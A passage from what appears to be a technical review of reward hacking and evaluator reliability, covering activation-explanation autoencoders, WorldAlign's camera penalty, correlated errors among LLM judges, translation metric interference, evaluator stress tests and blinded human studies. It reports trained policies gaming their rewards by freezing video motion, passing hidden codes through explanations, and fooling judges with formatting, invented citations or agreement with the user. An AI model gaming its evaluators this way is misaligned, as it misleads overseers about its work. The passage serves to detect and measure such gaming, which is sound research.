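Dingeto's flip test asks which individual claims the reconstruction depends on. A language model changes one claim, $c$, and leaves the rest of the explanation alone. The fall in score is

$$\Delta(c) = \text{score}(z) - \text{score}(z \text{ with } c \text{ changed})$$

and the claim counts as **grounded** if the fall exceeds a threshold. Of 1,517 specific claims from the released Qwen autoencoder, 4.2% were grounded at a threshold of 0.02, 2.1% at 0.05 and 1.6% at 0.10. The edits have to be small for this to work. One editing model often rewrote neighbouring words as well, which made the grounded share look about seven times larger.

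Dingeto treats the 2% as a lower bound. In a control, the method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Correcting for that detection rate would raise the grounded share to about 8%, which is still low. One likely reason is that the activation doesn't contain most of the details. Simple linear decoders recovered specific facts from it about a third as well as the general topic, so the policy may be filling in names and quotations that fit the theme.

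Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already tried deleting claims. On average, removing a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than removing a false one, which suggests that reconstruction rewards truth somewhat. But removing a false claim related to the text also hurt it more than removing an unrelated false one. Šekrst and Geld argue that closeness to the right topic explains both results, since true claims are usually the closest. The differences were noisy on individual texts, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider the reconstructor only a weak check on any one claim.

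### An independently trained reconstructor

Of these studies, only Dingeto's scores explanations with a reconstructor trained separately from the policy, and only in a small synthetic setting. The target models were small transformers trained on stories built from a template, so the correct answer was always known. Each story gave a character's name, a place and an object before the point where the program recorded the activation, and an activity and a final discovery after it. This is one explanation from a standard pair, with a reconstruction score of 0.94:

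| Explanation | Actual story | Fall in score when the word is changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Market | Forest | 0.10 |
| Mirror | Compass | 0.11 |
| Paint | Juggle | 0.14 |
| Shell | Bead | 0.00 |

The reconstruction depends on three false words and barely on the only true one. "Paint" cannot describe the activation, even poorly, because the target model had not yet reached the activity. The pair was using the word to carry some other information. Conventions like this appeared in all five standard runs.

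Dingeto then rescored the explanations with a reconstructor that had never trained on the pair's outputs. The grounded share of the parts carrying these codes fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while true claims stayed grounded. A weak reconstructor would probably have lost the true claims too. The overall score fell by 0.17 to 0.38. In another version, Dingeto trained the target models to keep the story's facts easy to read from their activations. New pairs then described those facts correctly, and the two reconstructors' scores differed by about 0.003.

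The same test on a full-sized language model would give a transferred share. Both reconstructors would score the explanations that the policy wrote for the same activations at the warm start and at the end of training. The new reconstructor would need training text from elsewhere, such as another model's summaries or explanations from a separately trained pair, because it could learn the same codes from this policy's explanations. Training on other text might make it less sensitive to this policy's style, so researchers would first need to calibrate it with a known improvement.

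A high transferred share would make private codes unlikely, but it wouldn't show that the explanations are true. Two independent reconstructors could both turn an explanation that names the wrong Korean king into a vector close to an activation about Korean history. This kind of error seems more likely than a private code in the released Qwen autoencoder, where the general topic accounts for most of the score.

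### More informative, but mostly unsupported

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether explanations become more informative on five tasks with known answers, using three Claude models. Performance improved on all five as the variance explained rose, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification task with Claude Opus 4.6, for example, performance rose from 83% to 86%.

Their practical results are harder to attribute to a quirk of the reconstructor. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the explanations suggested that it had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. So the researchers looked for training examples with translated prompts and untranslated answers, and found them. In a separate test, agents with access to the explanations but not the training data found the hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model.

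Lek and colleagues also found that explanations become more useful. They paired similar sources that give different answers to the same question, and had a separate judge, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, answer from an explanation alone. After the warm start, the judge gave the correct answer about 1.8 to 3 times as much probability with the right source's explanation as with the other source's. Within a few hundred updates, the ratio was between 3.3 and 11. Most of that increase came from the wrong explanation becoming more misleading. Compared with no explanation, the right one multiplied the probability of the correct answer by 1.2 to 1.3 at first and by 1.4 to 1.6 later.

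The same judge checked the explanations against the source text. It split each explanation into claims and labelled each claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported, quoting evidence for the first two labels. It skipped predictions and claims about the model's hidden reasoning. In the four autoencoders that Anthropic released, 76% to 93% of the checked claims were unsupported or contradicted. When Lek and colleagues trained their own autoencoders with the standard recipe on three models, the share was 78% to 84%, and it rose during training along with the variance explained.

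Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, by contrast, found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. The two teams used different models and judges, so it isn't clear why their trends differ. If the reward reliably favoured truth, we would expect claims to become more accurate as reconstruction improved, but neither team found this.

An explanation can be useful even when it is mostly unsupported. If it mentions the right dynasty but the wrong king, a judge can still use it to answer questions about the topic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading explanations for their themes and confirming hypotheses by other means. They also give more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, because these are more often true.

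Šekrst and Geld object that this advice helps least where people most want to use the method. A false claim about the input is easy to check against the text, but there is no text to check for a claim that the model secretly suspects a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence for such claims. In a toy task, they edited an explanation to say that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded, and converted the edit into a change in the activation. The model then chose odd numbers more often. Šekrst and Geld accept that the model's internal state influences the choice, but say the experiment doesn't show whether that state is a belief about reward or something else, such as a leaning towards a particular answer.

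### Rewarding supported claims

Dingeto tried rewarding the property that reconstruction neglects by training the released Qwen policy to make more grounded claims. The new reward rose, but in the separate flip test the grounded share at the 0.02 threshold was 4.2% both before and after reinforcement learning. The policy had merged and rearranged its sentences, which changed the units the reward counted.

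Bazzani and Mossing instead rewarded factual accuracy. Claude Opus 4.8 read the source text, four possible continuations and a group of explanations, and gave each explanation a score, $s$, from 1 to 9. The new reward was

$$r + \beta_f\,\frac{s - 5}{4}, \qquad \beta_f = 0.0213$$

so the best score added 0.0213 and the worst subtracted the same amount. With accuracy rewarded throughout training, the policy made fewer false claims, apparently by becoming vague. Where the standard policy had invented a link between a Korean club and a named university, the new one mentioned an academic event that probably involved a university. Bazzani and Mossing therefore added the reward only for 50 iterations at the end. Claim accuracy then improved substantially, and the vagueness score rose only from 3.2 to 3.6.

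But Opus 4.8 also measured claim accuracy in the final test, so some of the improvement may be specific to that judge, even though it had different instructions and checked one claim at a time.

Their other tests also show why the reconstruction score is a poor guide to when to stop training. During the first 100 iterations, explanations got better at revealing the period a book was written in and the method behind a maths answer. They then got worse at both, while the reconstruction reward kept rising.

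Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. An explanation that rules out north and south is informative, but the average of east and west is zero, the same as the average of all four directions. The reconstructor's best single guess therefore doesn't change, and the standard reward gives the explanation no credit. Their variant, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation, and rewards the policy when the explanation helps remove the noise. If the noisy copy points somewhere between north and east, ruling out north helps because it shows that the activation probably points east.

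| Target model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, standard reward | Same, with Flow-NLA | Classification accuracy, standard reward | Same, with Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

The judge's verdicts on these claims influenced neither the training nor the choice of checkpoint, so they are better evidence of improvement than the accuracy gain measured by Opus. Lek and colleagues caution that other differences between the runs may have contributed. Even with the new reward, well over half of the checked claims had no support in the source text.

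## Errors that two evaluators share

An error that two evaluators share doesn't show up in the gap between their gains, so a second evaluator can expose only the errors it doesn't share with the first. The clearest example of a shared error occurs when a video's camera hardly moves.

In the earlier vase example, a wrong depth estimate caused a 25-pixel mismatch when the camera moved one metre sideways. The mismatch shrinks in proportion to the movement, so it is a quarter of a pixel for one centimetre. If the camera stands still, the mismatch is zero whatever depth the reconstructor estimates. A still video of a still room will therefore get an almost perfect score from VGGT, Depth Anything 3 or any other reconstructor.

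Epipolar error has the same weakness. If no point moves, then $\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x}$, and any $F$ with $F^{\top} = -F$ satisfies $\mathbf{x}^{\top} F\,\mathbf{x} = 0$ for every point. A program that fits $F$ to such points will find such a matrix and report zero error.

### WorldAlign's camera penalty

He and colleagues designed WorldAlign for videos in which a person, animal or vehicle moves through a fixed setting. Ordinary reprojection error treats a walking dog as a fault in the scene. WorldAlign therefore tracks the moving subject and leaves its pixels out, both when it builds the point cloud and when it compares the pictures:

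$$E = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(n,x)\in\Omega} \lVert I_n(x) - \hat I_n(x) \rVert^2$$

Here $I_n(x)$ is the colour of pixel $x$ in frame $n$, $\hat I_n(x)$ is its colour in the drawing, and $\Omega$ contains the pixels outside the subject that the point cloud covers. The first reward is $-E$. The second penalises a camera that barely moves:

$$R_{\text{cam}} = -\max(0,\; \tau - m)$$

where $m$ adds the average distance the camera travels between neighbouring frames to the average angle it turns, and $\tau$ is 0.01. A video with $m = 0.004$ loses 0.006, and a video with $m$ above 0.01 loses nothing. The third reward is the judge's checklist about the subject.

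He and colleagues added these rewards one at a time to Wan2.2, a video generator with 5 billion parameters, and tested each version on 100 held-out prompts:

| Rewards used in training | Reprojection error | Epipolar error | Overall motion | Judge says the subject moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0396 | 0.463 | 0.63 | 63% |
| Reprojection with the subject included | 0.0223 | 0.298 | 0.24 | 18% |
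| The same, with the camera penalty | 0.0272 | 0.324 | 0.64 | 22% |
| Reprojection with the subject masked | 0.0215 | 0.289 | 0.42 | 55% |
| The same, with the camera penalty | 0.0262 | 0.317 | 0.70 | 64% |
| The same, with the camera penalty and checklist | 0.0260 | 0.321 | 0.72 | 85% |

The epipolar test finds matching points with SIFT, a hand-designed method that shares no training data or neural network with VGGT. Even so, training on the masked reward alone lowered epipolar error by 38% and reprojection error by 46%, while overall motion fell by a third. A researcher who saw only the two geometric errors would have reported that the gain transferred well.

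Most of that gain was probably real. With the camera penalty, the videos moved more than the untrained model's, and epipolar error still fell by 0.146, compared with 0.174 without the penalty. On that comparison, stillness explains about a sixth of the epipolar gain and a quarter of the reprojection gain. These figures are rough because He and colleagues trained each version only once.

They caught the trick by measuring overall motion, which it had reduced. This measure comes from VBench, a public set of video tests, and it also has a flaw, because camera movement can raise the score even when the subject stays still. In the third row, the camera moves again and overall motion recovers to 0.64, but the subject moves in only 22% of the videos. That 22% comes from the judge's answers, which are good evidence here because they weren't part of that run's reward. A separate measure of how well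 the subject keeps its appearance was highest, at 0.968, in the run with the most frozen subjects. He and colleagues correctly call that measure reward-independent, but it can still favour the same fault.

The comparison with rival methods on Wan2.1, a larger generator, shows the same pattern. Epipolar-DPO reached an epipolar error of 0.215, VideoGPA 0.243 and WorldAlign 0.264, all far below the base model's 0.469. But overall motion fell from 0.62 to 0.33 with Epipolar-DPO and to 0.42 with VideoGPA, while it rose to 0.74 with WorldAlign. He and colleagues attribute the rivals' gains largely to suppressed motion. Their own ablation casts some doubt on this, because stillness explained only a small part of the gain there. The comparison also puts the rivals at a disadvantage, because their rewards assume static scenes and He and colleagues retrained them on moving subjects.

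### Where shared errors come from

With a still camera, both evaluators measure a property that the trick satisfies. Evaluators can also share errors because they have a common origin:

- **The same training data.** The essay scorers in SWIM all learned from human grades of the same collection of student essays, so all of them may treat short, thin essays as badly written.
- **The same architecture.** Networks with the same design tend to learn the same shortcuts. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that a shared base architecture raised two models' agreement on wrong answers by about 8 percentage points.
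- **The same rubric or definition of success.** Any judge that applies the burn rubric correctly will ignore the toothpaste advice, which is how the medical answers could win with the rubric and lose without it.
- **One model distilled from another.** In distillation, a model learns to imitate another model's outputs, including the mistakes. The small reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiment learned from the gold model's labels, so they would have inherited any fondness it had for long answers.

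### How often language models make the same mistake

Kim and colleagues measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Across 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if the models had picked among the wrong options at random. Across 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

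Two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 2 to 7 points more often than two from different companies. On HELM, accuracy had a larger effect than company, with fitted agreement 13.5 points higher for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. Replacing a frontier judge with one from another company may therefore add less independence than the change suggests. Faulty answer keys could explain part of the effect, because two accurate models that both give the right answer will seem to share a mistake if the key is wrong.

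Company names are also an unreliable guide to which models are related. Llama 3.2 90B Vision, which builds on a text-only Llama model, chose the same wrong answer as Llama 3.1 70B 97% of the time. A model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed even more often, at 99.9%, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

Shared mistakes can make a judge favour its own family without any preference for a familiar style. Suppose a judge marks answers by comparing them with its own. The judge is right on 80% of questions and the policy on 60%. Both are right on 55% and both wrong on 15%. If $c$ is the chance that they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, the policy's judged accuracy is

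$$0.55 + 0.15\,c$$

With $c = 1/3$, this gives the correct 60%. HELM's average of 0.6 gives 64%, and a close relative with $c = 0.9$ gives 68.5%. Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used each company's best model as a judge. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate models, because a judge of this kind can't credit a right answer to a question it got wrong. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pair of judge and model against known answers.

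Gehrmann reports a similar overlap on a task closer to ordinary judging, deciding whether an article supports a summary. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict on 89% of summaries, but the language models he tested matched the human label only 70 to 74% of the time. If two judges are each wrong on 28% of summaries and disagree on 11%, both are wrong on 22.5%, so when one is wrong, the other is also wrong about 80% of the time. Some of these apparent mistakes may be bad labels, since the human raters agreed with each other on only 73% of summaries.

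A larger panel doesn't remove errors that all its evaluators share. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes 160 questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark that all 37 models in the study got wrong. On one question, all 37 chose the same wrong option out of nine, and on six other questions, 36 of the models chose the same wrong option.

### Metric interference in translation

Translation researchers have measured what happens to related evaluators when a system optimises one of them. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call the problem **metric interference**. They had a translation model write 20 candidates for each sentence and used a metric to select one, treating the other candidates as stand-ins for a correct translation. COMET, BLEURT, CometKiwi and XCOMET are neural networks that estimate translation quality. BLEU and chrF count words or characters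 shared with a human translation. These are the scores from English into Chinese:

| Method of choosing the translation | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | XCOMET | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 87.27 | 43.23 | 44.46 |
| Selection by COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 87.95 | 39.75 | 40.21 |
| Selection by BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 87.61 | 38.91 | 39.14 |

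Selecting translations by their COMET scores also raised their CometKiwi and XCOMET scores, while BLEU fell by more than 4 points. CometKiwi and XCOMET have similar designs and training data to COMET. BLEURT fell slightly for this language pair, but all the neural metrics improved for the other three. The drop in BLEU doesn't prove that the translations got worse, because a good translation can use different words from the human one.

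The sentence-level results are more informative. When Pombal and colleagues compared a large translation model with a small one, COMET and chrF agreed on the direction of change for over 70% of sentences. After selection by COMET, sentences whose chrF scores hadn't changed still gained almost 2 COMET points on average. Selection by BLEURT also inflated COMET scores relative to chrF, but less. Pombal and colleagues found the same distortion when they compared COMET with human scores, so chrF is unlikely to be the cause.

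Language-model judges showed the problem too. When Prometheus 2 selected the Chinese-to-English translations, the average score it gave rose from 3.54 to 4.06, and the score from a second judge, InstructScore, also improved slightly. Scores on two translation metrics, COMET and chrF, fell. Someone who used InstructScore as the held-out evaluator would have seen weak support for a gain that both metrics contradict.

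Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MintAdjust. It learns to predict the interfering metric's score from several other metrics, using translations from systems that weren't optimised for the interfering metric. The prediction then replaces the actual score for the optimised system. MintAdjust ranked translations more accurately than the interfering metric for most language pairs, but it can't help if all the other metrics have the same bias.

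A simpler precaution is to choose evaluators that work differently. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) used CometKiwi only to select translations, then reported five other metrics, including BLEU and a character-based one. People also rated the English–Japanese output.

### Why averaging several reward models isn't enough

Before rubric judges became common, researchers often tried to limit reward hacking with an ensemble: they trained several reward models and averaged the scores, or distrusted outputs on which the models disagreed. Averaging reduces private error but leaves shared error alone. With $k$ models, the variance of the average error is

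$$\sigma_s^2 + \frac{\sigma_p^2}{k}$$

where $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance of the shared error and $\sigma_p^2$ that of each model's private error. The earlier invented example had a shared variance of 5 and a private variance of 4, which add up to 9. Four reward models reduce this to 6, and no number of models can bring it below 5.

Disagreement within the ensemble has the same limit, because the models will agree wherever they share a mistake. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) used such disagreement as one of several ways to detect outputs that gamed a judge. Disagreement had an F1 score of 0.687, compared with 0.534 for flagging long answers. F1 combines the share of warnings that are correct with the share of gamed outputs found.

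### Measuring the overlap in advance

Before relying on a second evaluator, researchers can estimate how much error it shares with the first. They need outputs that people have rated, with all scores on a common scale. Each evaluator's error is its score minus the human rating, and the correlation between the two evaluators' errors measures the overlap. Kim and colleagues did this for language models that rated how well résumés matched job descriptions. The errors of two models from different companies correlated at about 0.65 on average.

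The calculation subtracts the same human rating from both scores, so noise in that rating makes the evaluators' errors look correlated. If the rating is too low, both evaluators seem too generous. When the rating's noise is as large as each evaluator's own error, two independent evaluators will show an error correlation of 0.5. Using two raters per output corrects this, with one person's rating subtracted from the first evaluator's score and the other's from the second. The covariance of the two errors then excludes the raters' individual noise but still includes any bias that people share.

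It matters even more which outputs people rate. Suppose two evaluators share one mistake, which is to overrate still videos by 5 points, and their private errors have a standard deviation of 2. If a fraction $f$ of the videos are still, the errors correlate at

$$\rho = \frac{25 f(1-f)}{25 f(1-f) + 4}$$

For an ordinary generator with 1% still videos, the correlation between the two evaluators' errors is 0.06, so the evaluators look independent. If training raises the fraction of still videos to 40%, the correlation is 0.6, although the evaluators haven't changed.

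It is therefore best to test evaluators on outputs from a policy that has already hacked the reward. Developers can produce such outputs by training briefly without safeguards. In WorldAlign, for example, the run that included the subject and had no camera penalty would supply many frozen videos. Akter and colleagues also show that a calibration on ordinary outputs quickly goes out of date. As they trained models to write summaries that GPT-4 rated highly, the correlation between GPT-4's scores and human scores fell from 0.84 at the first checkpoint to 0.61 at the tenth.

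### Tests that need no second evaluator

Some errors are easier to find by changing the output and scoring it again with the same evaluator. For example, a program can repeat one photograph for 80 frames or fade a video's colours by 10%. If the geometry score improves, the evaluator has a weakness that a policy could exploit. Scoring the same videos with the second evaluator shows whether it shares the weakness.

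Akter and colleagues turned this idea into **Evaluator Stress Tests** for text. For each response, a program makes five versions with a different format, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headings, and keeps the length within 5%. It makes five more that keep the format but paraphrase the text or extract its main points. Automatic checks reject versions whose meaning has drifted. Let $\Delta_{\text{fmt}}$ be the average fall in the judge's score when the format changes, and $\Delta_{\text{cnt}}$ the average fall when the text changes. The test statistic is

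$$G = \frac{\Delta_{\text{fmt}}}{\Delta_{\text{fmt}} + \Delta_{\text{cnt}} + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The test flags the response if $G$ exceeds 0.6.

In one example, the judge gave a clear summary 8.1 out of 10 and people gave it 7.9. With $\Delta_{\text{fmt}} = 0.08$ and $\Delta_{\text{cnt}} = 0.15$, $G$ is 0.35, so the summary passes. Another summary was repetitive and full of headings and bullet points. The judge gave it 8.2, but people gave it 5.1. Its $\Delta_{\text{fmt}}$ of 0.31 and $\Delta_{\text{cnt}}$ of −0.12 put $G$ at about 1.6, although the paper gives its range as 0 to 1, so the formula needs a rule for negative values. The content test is also rather weak, because a faithful paraphrase doesn't make an answer worse. Planting a factual error would be a better test of whether the judge responds to content.

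Akter and colleagues combined the stress test with two other detectors, one that tracks the correlation between judge and human scores and one that flags right answers with invalid reasoning. They tested the combination on 1,200 examples labelled by people. Their headline precision of 74.2% and recall of 78.6% are identical to the results for the best of the eight combinations of task and judge. Their ablation gives 71.7% and 75.2% for the full system, which is close to the average of the eight. About 17% of the examples (205) were gamed. At the ablation's rates, the system would find about 154 of them, miss 51 and wrongly flag 61 honest responses.

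The stress test works only for errors that depend on format. Akter and colleagues built 150 examples each of three other tricks:

| Type of gaming | Found by the stress test | Found by tracking correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on format | 76% | 48% |
| Confident false claims | 14% | 70% |
| Agreeing with the user | 12% | 67% |
| Invented citations | 18% | 71% |

An invented citation convinces the judge whether it appears in a list or a paragraph, so reformatting the response does not expose the error, and human scores were needed to find it.

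### When disagreement doesn't mean hacking

Some false alarms come from real improvements in format. For example, headings can make an answer more useful in instruction-following tasks, where Akter and colleagues found gaming harder to separate from improvement than in summaries. Other false alarms are unrelated to the policy and occur because the two evaluators answered different questions or had different information.

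*MisconceptDialogue* (Lee, Woo et al., 2026) provides an example of each. Five language models tutored a simulated student who held a mathematical misconception, and the student then tried a new problem. A program that looked for the exact answer counted 42.1% of 2,250 lessons as successful. GPT-5-mini, which also gave credit for sound reasoning, counted 81.3%. Judges from Anthropic and Google counted 75.4% and 78.2%.

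The 39-point gap comes from the definition of success, and no policy had trained on either score. The judges agreed with each other for a similar reason, since they all credited understanding. Human raters agreed with them too, scoring 88% of 100 clear dialogues as successes, compared with 85 to 89% for the judges. But the raters had also been told to look for understanding and not just the right number. Their agreement is good evidence that the judges apply the definition as people do, but not that the definition is right. In 727 lessons, GPT-5-mini credited an answer in which even a more tolerant program couldn't find the correct number.

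In another comparison, six judges gave average success rates from 21% to 50% for the same tutors, and GPT-5.4 was among the strictest at 26%. Lee and colleagues traced much of this spread to mismatched context in the grading. When GPT-5.4 graded the 2,250 lessons with the same context as GPT-5-mini, it gave 78.5%, less than 3 points below GPT-5-mini. Some of the original spread may still be due to the judges, because the two comparisons used different dialogues and Lee and colleagues don't report a matched rerun for Mistral-7B, the other strict judge.

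A mismatch that lowers every score by the same amount cancels out when researchers compare a policy before and after training. But a judge that can't see the original problem may also be less able to tell good answers from bad ones, which makes a real gain look smaller and can be mistaken for reward hacking. With little extra compute, researchers can check for this by rerunning the training judge with the held-out judge's instructions and context. If the gain shrinks there too, the instructions or context explain at least part of the gap.

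## Blinded human studies

Human ratings can reveal an error that all the automatic evaluators share. For example, any reconstructor gives a still video an almost perfect score, but a person who asked for a walk through a house can see that the camera never leaves the hall. People make mistakes too, because they get tired, favour bright pictures, and miss errors they lack the knowledge to spot. But these mistakes mostly have different causes from those of a depth network or a rubric judge, so people and automatic evaluators are less likely to be wrong in the same cases.

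How independent human ratings are depends on the reward being tested. HPSv3 and VideoReward imitate human preferences, so a policy trained on either can learn to exploit human tastes that the raters in the final test may share. Ratings are more independent of a reward based on geometry, which has less in common with those tastes.

### Designing the comparison

To test whether training improved a video generator, a team should give the same prompts to the versions from before and after training. A fixed rule, such as taking the first output, should decide which videos the raters see. Otherwise the new version might win because it had easier prompts or because someone picked its best videos.

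The rater sees the two videos side by side, and a program randomly chooses which goes on the left so that position bias doesn't favor either version. Suppose the versions are equally good, but raters can't decide on 20% of the pairs and choose the left video for those. If the new version is always on the left, it wins half of the other 80% plus all of the 20%, for a total of 60%. With random placement, it wins 50% on average.

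The team also hides the systems' names, as ActReview did, because raters who know which version is new may expect it to be better. The raters should have no stake in the result, because hidden names don't help much if a rater built the system. That person may recognise its style and wants it to win.

Raters should be able to declare a tie. Otherwise, those who see no difference have to pick at random, which hides how often training changed nothing visible. Several people should rate each pair, or at least a subset of pairs, so that one person's taste doesn't decide the result.

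The team should also report how often the raters agree. Two people choosing at random between two videos agree half the time, so researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If observed agreement is 70% and chance agreement is 50%, kappa is 0.4. A low value can mean that the raters were careless, that they understood the question differently, or that the videos hardly differ.

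The team should choose the main question and the number of comparisons before anyone sees a rating. If it tests five independent questions at the usual 5% level and no real differences exist, it has a 23% chance of getting at least one false positive, and it could then present the question that produced it as the main one.

### How many comparisons are enough

Suppose 18 of 30 comparisons favour the new system. With $\hat p = 0.6$, $n = 30$ and $z = 1.96$, the 95% interval by Wilson's formula is

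$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

which runs from about 42% to 75%. The result is compatible with a modest preference for the old system and with a three-to-one preference for the new one. The new system would have to win at least 21 of the 30 comparisons to rule out an even split. If people's true preference for it is 60%, that happens only about 18% of the time.

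To have an 80% chance of detecting a true preference $p$, a study needs about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

comparisons:

| True preference for the new system | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 70% | 47 |
| 80% | 20 |

These numbers exclude ties. If a quarter of the pairs end in a tie, detecting a 60% preference takes about 260 pairs.

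Extra raters help less than extra prompts, because people who look at the same pair tend to give the same verdict. If $m$ raters judge each of $n$ pairs and their verdicts correlate at $\rho$, the ratings are worth about

$$\frac{nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With three raters, 100 pairs and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 ratings are worth 150. A team with a limited budget can have several people rate a subset, to measure agreement, and spend the rest on new prompts.

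### EgoForge

*EgoForge* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined human ratings with several automatic checks. The model generates first-person videos, such as hands pouring coffee, from a picture, an instruction and optionally a second picture showing the scene from outside. After ordinary fine-tuning, it made six videos for each of 2,000 prompts. GPT-5.5 scored each video on whether it reached the goal, kept the surroundings unchanged and showed plausible motion. A fourth score came from PSNR, LPIPS and FVD, which compare generated videos with real ones. Training then moved the generator towards videos that scored above the average for their prompt and away from the others.

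Twenty unpaid volunteers rated videos for 25 prompts on a scale from 1 to 5:

| What people rated | Before reward training | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the instruction | 3.94 | 4.75 | +0.81 |
| Objects keep their identity | 4.16 | 4.71 | +0.55 |
| Background stays stable | 4.21 | 4.48 | +0.27 |
| Motion is smooth | 4.02 | 4.25 | +0.23 |

The paper doesn't report how much the ratings varied. If the change per prompt had a standard deviation of 1 point, 25 prompts would give a margin of error of about 0.4 points either way, and only the first two of the four gains would be larger than that margin. The volunteers also rated overall quality, and the final model got 4.58, but the before-and-after comparison omits that rating. Shen and colleagues call the study blind and print the raters' instructions, but they don't say whether names were hidden, whether the order was random,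 or how well the raters agreed, so a reader can't judge how well the blinding worked.

The reward ranked videos much as people did. The total reward had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the mean human rating, where 1 means identical orders and about 0 means unrelated ones. The correlations between the four parts of the reward and the matching human questions ranged from 0.71 to 0.79. The paper doesn't report whether this agreement holds among the trained model's videos alone. If the figures pool videos from strong and weak generators, differences in quality between generators could account for much of the correlation. Akter and colleagues found that a judge's agreement with people can also fall during training, which is another reason to calculate the correlation separately for the trained model.

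Shen and colleagues also looked at four metrics not included in the reward. For this test, any outside picture came from the start of the clip, so it couldn't show how the action ends.

| Metric | What it compares | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-Score | Content of the frames with the real recording | 58.07 | 60.40 |
| CLIP-Score | Frames with the instruction | 37.65 | 38.90 |
| SSIM | Structure of the frames with the real recording | 0.75 | 0.78 |
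| Flow MSE (lower is better) | Motion with the real recording | 4.03 | 2.94 |

They rightly exclude PSNR, LPIPS and FVD from this evidence, because training optimised those metrics. But DINO-Score, SSIM and Flow MSE, like the reward, measure closeness to real recordings. CLIP-Score doesn't use the recordings, and its rise is consistent with the human ratings, which improved most for instruction following.

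Shen and colleagues also tested whether a video could score well by staying still. They repeated a picture of the finished task for the length of a clip. GPT-5.5 gave this clip 0.82 for looking like the goal, but only 0.21 for plausible cause and effect and 0.30 for keeping the original surroundings. The total was 0.44, below the median of 0.68 for generated videos. This is good evidence that training wouldn't usually reward a still clip. It could on a hard prompt, because training compares a video only with others for the same prompt, and 0.44 would count as good if the rest averaged 0.3.

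They also repeated the reward training with Qwen3-VL in place of GPT-5.5 as the judge:

| Model | FVD (lower is better) | DINO-Score |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 218.72 | 58.92 |
| Trained with GPT-5.5 | 182.25 | 61.25 |
| Trained with Qwen3-VL | 187.9 | 60.8 |

Training with Qwen3-VL as the judge instead of GPT-5.5 produced about 81% of the DINO-Score gain and 85% of the FVD gain, though FVD was part of the reward in both runs. The improvement therefore doesn't depend on a quirk of GPT-5.5. The two judges could still make the same errors, since their scores for 300 test videos had a rank correlation of 0.78. The paper reports no human ratings of the model trained with Qwen3-VL.

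### Thirty prompts and one author

Han, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, studied a question that human raters could have settled. They trained an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5-M, to write requested text in its pictures, for example on a signpost. A text-reading program chose the training pairs. It scores only the lettering, so an ugly picture with the right words scores well. Their method, ThermoDPO, adds a term meant to keep outputs close to what the pretrained model would produce. They compared it with FlowDPO, a version of DPO for this kind of generator, and with plain fine-tuning on the winning pictures. GenEval checks whether a picture contains what the prompt specifies. UniReward and HPSv3 are reward models.

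| Training | Text accuracy (the reward) | GenEval | HPSv3 | UniReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.63 | 8.68 | 3.03 |
| FlowDPO | 0.70 | 0.46 | 6.83 | 2.89 |
| Winning pictures only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 9.59 | 3.19 |
| ThermoDPO | 0.87 | 0.65 | 9.46 | 3.16 |

FlowDPO shows the usual pattern of reward hacking, with a higher reward and lower scores on every other measure. ThermoDPO improved all four scores, by 16.0% on average, the best result in the paper. But without the reward, its average gain is 5.5%, compared with 9.0% for plain fine-tuning on the winning pictures. Plain fine-tuning therefore does better on the held-out evaluators, while ThermoDPO writes text more accurately.

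The only annotator in the human comparison was an author of the paper, who judged pictures for 30 prompts. Parts of the design are sound. The methods were compared on the same prompts, which were the first 30 in the test set rather than a favourable selection. The annotator could declare ties and judged text accuracy and visual quality separately. Han and colleagues report that ThermoDPO's pictures generally won on visual quality and were competitive on text accuracy.

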